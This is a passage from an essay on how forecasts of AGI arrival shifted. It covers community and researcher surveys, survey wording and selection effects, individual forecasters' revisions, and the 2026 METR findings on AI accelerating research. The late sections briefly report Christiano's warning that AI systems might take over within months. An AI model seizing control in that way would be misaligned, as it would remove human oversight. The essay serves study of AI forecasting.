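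A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) returned to the task with larger models in the style of GPT-3. The researchers gave the people comparing summaries more careful training, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and collected choices in large batches so they could check the quality. People preferred the smaller preference-trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. They preferred the larger preference-trained model's summaries about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length.

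Both papers gave long-term safety as a reason for the work. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that amplification and debate would need people and machines to communicate in natural language. Stiennon and colleagues observed that a summariser's invented facts are easy to spot and do little harm, but expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be subtler and more dangerous. The research also made language models more useful, so companies had a commercial reason to fund it.

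By the time of GPT-3, safety researchers could study alignment in the same systems that were changing people's timelines. When Christiano made his case for prosaic alignment in 2016, the best systems available to study played video games. GPT-3 was a much more plausible ancestor of AGI, and several of the people who built it saw it that way. In 2021 Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which trained its own large language models so it could do safety research on them.

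## How far forecasts moved, among whom, and how they have fared

Irpan wrote about his timeline because it had changed. People whose forecasts stay the same have less reason to publish them, so a collection of public revisions tends to exaggerate how far opinion has moved. Surveys that ask a large group the same question every few years partly avoid this problem. The two longest series cover LessWrong readers and machine learning researchers. Neither shows a clear move towards earlier dates in the years just after ImageNet, and the researchers' forecasts hardly moved until after GPT-3.

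### LessWrong readers

In LessWrong's community surveys, readers say when they expect the "singularity", roughly the point at which machine intelligence makes the world change faster than people can follow. They may expect AGI some years earlier.

| Survey | Median date | Middle half of answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2067 | – | 166 |
| 2011 | 2080 | 2050–2150 | 1,090 |
| 2013 | 2089 | 2060–2150 | up to 1,195 |
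| 2014 | 2090 | 2060–2150 | 1,177 |
| 2016 | 2080 | – | 1,233 |
| 2022 | 2043 | 2035–2060 | 132 |
| 2023 | 2040 | 2033–2060 | 397 |

The 2009 and 2011 counts include everyone who took the survey, while the later counts include only people who answered this question. The 2013 and 2022 medians exclude past dates and dates with more than four digits, which some respondents typed in as a joke.

Between 2011 and 2014, while deep learning took over the ImageNet contest and DeepMind published its Atari system, the median forecast shifted later by ten years. By 2016 it had returned to 2080. The big change came between 2016 and 2022. About a quarter of the 2014 answers were 2060 or earlier, compared with about three-quarters of those in 2022 and 2023. The surveys in between were small (*2022 Survey Results* reports about 300 people in 2017 and 61 in 2020), so the shift is hard to date more precisely.

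The wording also varied. In 2011 one respondent complained that the survey would count a blank as a prediction that the singularity would never happen. The 2016 form told people to leave the question blank if they thought a singularity very unlikely, and otherwise to answer on the assumption that it would happen. Excluding doubters should make the median earlier, but it cannot explain a fall of almost 40 years after 2016. Some readers in 2011 suspected that an earlier question mentioning 2100 had pulled answers towards that year. The organiser had swapped the question order after 104 responses and found no significant difference.

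The 2011 answers don't fit well with another old suspicion about such forecasts, that people predict great events just in time to live to see them. The median respondent was 25 and, by one reader's calculation from life tables, could expect to live until about 2061, 19 years before the median date.

### Machine learning researchers

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the survey behind the forecast dates in *Superintelligence*. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups: participants at a conference on the theory of AI, participants at AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI authors. They received 170 replies, only 29 of them from the most-cited authors.

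Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed the field more systematically. In 2016 they wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and they repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in late 2019.

| Survey | Replies | What the machines must be able to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | 170 (31%) | Most human professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
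| 2016, Grace and colleagues | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | a few hundred | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| 2022, Grace and colleagues | 738 (17%) | As in 2016 | about 2060 |
| 2023, Grace and colleagues | 2,778 (15%) | As in 2016 | 2047 |

The 2016 survey used a harder test and had different respondents, so the jump from 2040 to 2061 does not show that researchers became more pessimistic. The later rows are easier to compare. Between 2016 and 2022, DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI released GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the researchers' combined date stayed within a year or so of 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The 2023 survey also invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of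 two, so part of the change could reflect who was invited.

Zhang's group resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016 and found that their combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The sample was small and the change was not statistically significant, so this is poor evidence that researchers' timelines lengthened. But it is the only direct comparison of the same researchers in these surveys, and it doesn't support the idea that they were moving towards earlier dates. The 2019 respondents did expect several nearer milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016, but people can be impressed by recent progress and still think the last tasks are far away.

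Low response rates are a continuing concern. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and might have answered differently from those who did. Grace's group has also run a 2024 survey. In July 2025, Grace wrote that she expected to publish the results soon, in reply to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025).

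### How much the question matters

The wording of a question can change a survey's forecast date more than any breakthrough has. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, some participants answered questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others answered questions about "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

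| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the dates for occupations in the last column should be no later than the dates for tasks beside them. In 2023 they were 69 years later. Part of the reason may be that respondents first considered individual occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a particular hard job may make it harder to imagine machines doing all jobs.

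The form of the answer had a smaller effect. Some participants named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, while others gave the probability that it would exist a set number of years ahead. The second group's forecasts put HLMI later.

The organisers also have to turn thousands of partial answers into one curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that they first fit a full probability distribution to each person's three points and then combine the distributions. Both steps require judgement. Suppose three researchers give HLMI by 2050 probabilities of 90%, 30% and 20%. The mean is 47% and the median is 30%, so 2050 is close to the group's 50% date if the organisers use the mean, but well before it if they use the median.

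In a survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would judge, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, but the institute changed the wording in November 2025 after critics pointed out that the panelists had been predicting one another's future opinions.

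The surveys can still measure change. If a wording adds 50 years to everyone's answer in every round, the difference between rounds stays the same. From 2016 to 2022, the every-task date hardly moved, while the every-occupation date moved 26 years further into the future. Both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. But a single survey can support almost any view of how close AGI is, depending on which question one quotes.

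### Newcomers can shift an average

Even a perfectly worded survey can mislead if the people answering it change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forum has 1,000 readers with an average date of 2090. Over ten years 900 of them leave, and 500 newcomers arrive who already expected the singularity in 2040. The new average is

(100 × 2090 + 500 × 2040) / 600 ≈ 2048

The forum's date has moved 42 years earlier and nobody has changed their mind.

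LessWrong's readership did turn over on roughly this scale. Of the 525 people in the 2023 survey who said how long they had been in the community, 92 had been there for more than ten years, so at most about one in six could have answered the 2013 survey as established members. The share of respondents who worked in AI also rose, from about 3% in 2013 and 2014 to 18% in 2022 and 16% in 2023. Concern about AI had become one of the main reasons to join the community, and people who think AGI is a century away have less reason to join. The fall from 2090 to 2040 therefore reflects both people changing their minds and changes in who was answering, and the published figures do not separate the two.

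A poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, gave a median of 2035 for AI that can do experts' intellectual work and 2038.5 for the singularity. LessWrong's 2023 figures for the same questions were 2030 and 2040. The two communities overlap heavily, so their agreement adds little evidence that the forecasts are right.

Selection also affects whose forecasts become famous. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had predicted since about 2000 that human-level AGI would arrive in the 2020s. In December 2011 he left his forecast unchanged, with a most likely year of 2025 and a mean of 2028. The mean was later because his distribution was log-normal, with a long tail of late dates. In 2023 he still gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has likewise kept to a date in the late 2020s for decades. Deep learning did not shorten either man's timeline. Legg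 was already confident in his forecast when he helped start DeepMind, whose results later persuaded other people.

These two cases do not show that the early optimists were right in general. In 1999 Hans Moravec moved his forecast from 2010 to 2040. People now remember Legg and Kurzweil partly because their dates had not yet passed when the field's forecasts came close to theirs.

### Taylor's argument about incentives

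In her July 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, Jessica Taylor, the former leader of MIRI's machine-learning agenda, argued that people have a reason to favour short timelines whatever the evidence, because near dates bring in more money and attention than distant ones. Her historical example was Japan's Fifth Generation project, a 1980s government programme to build intelligent computers, which researchers elsewhere used to argue for more funding of their own. She was most suspicious of an AI organisation whose forecast of AGI within about 20 years outsiders could not refute, because it kept many of its reasons secret on the grounds that revealing them would bring AGI closer.

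Readers objected to the word "scam" because it suggests deliberate deceit, and people can respond to incentives sincerely. There were also pressures in the opposite direction. Nils Nilsson had described colleagues who kept to modest goals to protect their reputations, and Karnofsky had met researchers who were afraid of looking unserious. An academic in 2013 probably risked more by predicting AGI for 2030 than for 2080, though by 2019 the reverse may have been true for a researcher at an AI company or a safety nonprofit. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that company heads compete for investment and gain from saying that AGI is close, and compared them to tobacco executives talking about tobacco.

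The best evidence on how peers influence a forecaster comes from Eli Lifland, who studies AI timelines at the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), he says that in 2021 he discounted short timelines because people drawn to AI safety tend to hold them. In mid-2024 his median forecast moved from 2038 to 2035, at least partly because he had been spending time with people whose timelines were shorter. Taylor feared this kind of influence, though those people may also have known things Lifland did not.

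The same record contains evidence against a purely social explanation. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo became widely known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within two years. A forecaster who wanted attention would have defended the date in the title. Kokotajlo had already pushed his median forecast back to 2028 by publication, and he pushed it back to 2030 later that year, after which several newspapers reported that he had delayed his predicted date for the end of the world.

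### The same people, year by year

Individual records get round the problem of changing membership, because the person stays the same.

| Forecaster | Median date, with the year of the forecast in brackets |
|---|---|
| Cotra, transformative AI | 2050 (2020), about 2040 (2022) |
| Irpan, AGI | 2050 (2015), 2045 (2020), 2045 (2024) |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2070 (2018), 2050 (early 2020), 2030 (late 2020), 2027 (late 2022), end of 2030 (January 2026) |
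| Lifland, AGI | 2060 (2021), 2050 (2022), 2038 (January 2024), 2031 (April 2025), 2035 (January 2026) |

Kokotajlo's first two figures are reconstructions. In 2018 he gave human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040, which Lifland guesses corresponds to a median of about 2070. The late 2020 figure refers to a "point of no return", which might come before AGI. Even so, most of the change in his forecast came during 2020, the year of the scaling laws and GPT-3. He had been following the field since about 2013, and AlphaGo had not persuaded him that AGI was near.

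Irpan again changed the spread of his forecast more than its midpoint. According to Best of AI's *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up (Again)* (2024), a summary of his post, he now gave AGI a 10% chance by 2028, seven years earlier than in his 2020 forecast, but kept his 50% and 90% dates at 2045 and 2070. He had become more confident that scaling would remove many of the obstacles that worried researchers.

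In August 2022, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, which tripled the odds from about 0.18 to about 0.54. A reader found it strange that her numbers implied a 10% chance by 2026, only 5% more over the next four years, and then 20% more over the following six, and suggested moving the first date to 2027 or 2028. Personal distributions like hers are imprecise in the tails, which matter most to someone deciding how urgently to act.

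People still disagree about what Cotra's 2020 report got right. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, writes that events have borne out most of the assumptions her critics attacked, but that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible. A harsher reply on LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, argues that estimating the computation AGI needs was the hard part of the job, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

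The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because a calculation with a sound structure can still give a bad date if one input is wrong. The simplified version of her calculation assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every three years, and it found that a developer could afford the model in about 2043. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, later estimated that the halving time for language models had been about eight months. Using that figure and changing nothing else brings the date forward to about 2029.

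### November 2026

Forecasters moved their dates both earlier and later during 2025, then sharply earlier. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

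Three months later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably causing most of the ongoing acceleration. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the investigation, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that this was a bigger change than it sounds.

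Cotra worked backwards from a doubling in the pace of overall progress to the research labour it would require. Capabilities grow through better methods and more computing power. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. Cotra's simple model gives these two inputs equal weight, so with computing power held fixed, progress on methods rises with the square root of the researchers' labour. Speeding it up by a factor of two to three therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement, and she arrived at a very uncertain estimate of about ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. If the acceleration causes further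 acceleration, she wrote, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would dismiss all its human researchers to keep, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028.

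They used more than one method. Extending recent progress in a straight line gave the end of 2027 at the latest. Extending the staff's reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. These estimates are less independent than they look, because most start from the same company's recent data.

METR withheld most of the evidence it found most informative, so other forecasters are again relying on reasons they cannot inspect. Taylor's complaint in 2019 was about an organisation vouching for itself. Here an outside evaluator assessed the evidence, which partly answers her objection.

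The change went beyond one group. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of reactions to the METR report, Mowshowitz (2026) says that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that Christiano warns AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. In 2016, Christiano had to argue that AGI built from known methods was worth preparing for. Mowshowitz also discusses the many people who remain sceptical.

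### Which forecasts can be scored

Very few of the AGI forecasts made from 2013 to 2020 can be judged yet. The LessWrong commenter who predicted in 2013 that AGI would arrive in 2025 was too early, and AGI did not come from OpenCog. The ten years in Musk's 2014 warning of "something seriously dangerous" have also passed, but he never said what would count. Muehlhauser's median of 2065, the researchers' 2061 and Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance by 2036 remain open.

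Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, and researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 10% chance by 2025. Both dates have passed without HLMI. Each forecast implied a 90% chance of that outcome, so it is almost no evidence about whether 10% was the right number.

Short-range forecasts have produced a clearer record. In December 2011, Legg said he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. He described a system with basic sight, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato appeared in 2022, more than two years after his deadline. It was a single network that could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and control a robot arm, but it had no hearing.

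Most of the other wrong forecasts underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on two tests a year later. The forecasters expected a score of about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The actual scores were about 50% and 68%. Lifland cited his own poor forecasts for these tests when he moved his median to 2050. Machine learning researchers also underestimated progress in programming. In 2022 they expected AI to be writing simple Python programs in about 2027. In 2023 they moved that date up to 2025, although models could arguably already do it.

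Early in 2022, Yudkowsky and Christiano each estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano, who expected smoother progress, said 8%, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability, so the result is modest evidence for his view. It would not do much to change the mind of someone who had good reasons to side with Christiano.

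By 2025 some forecasters had become more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey in which half the participants expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. This matters for Taylor's argument because if incentives alone had produced their short timelines, their predictions for the coming year should also have been too optimistic. Cotra entered the same exercise and found that she had somewhat overestimated test scores and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

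She did worse in 2026. In January she published predictions for the year, and in February she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her predictions about software engineering already looked much too conservative. She had also given a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year and a 5% chance that AI would outperform top experts in general.

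Forecasts of AGI itself may be hard to score even when their dates arrive. Irpan's definition requires AI to match people in 95% of economically valuable work. In a LessWrong discussion of his 2020 post, *Alex Irpan*, one reader observed that machines arguably do most work already, because they have taken over so much of farming. The reader proposed comparing spending instead, with AGI arriving when the world spends 20 times as much on computing as on wages. But the reader suspected that this might never happen, even with strongly superhuman AI.

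Most of these forecasts gave AGI only a small chance of arriving by the end of 2028. In 2015, Irpan put the chance of AGI before 2045 at less than 10%. In 2020, Cotra gave less than 15% to its arrival before 2036. The machine learning researchers of 2016, whose median was about a decade later than hers, gave a little over 10% to its arrival by the end of 2028. Legg's 2011 forecast, which had a mean of 2028 and a long tail of later dates, implied that arrival by then was slightly more likely than not.
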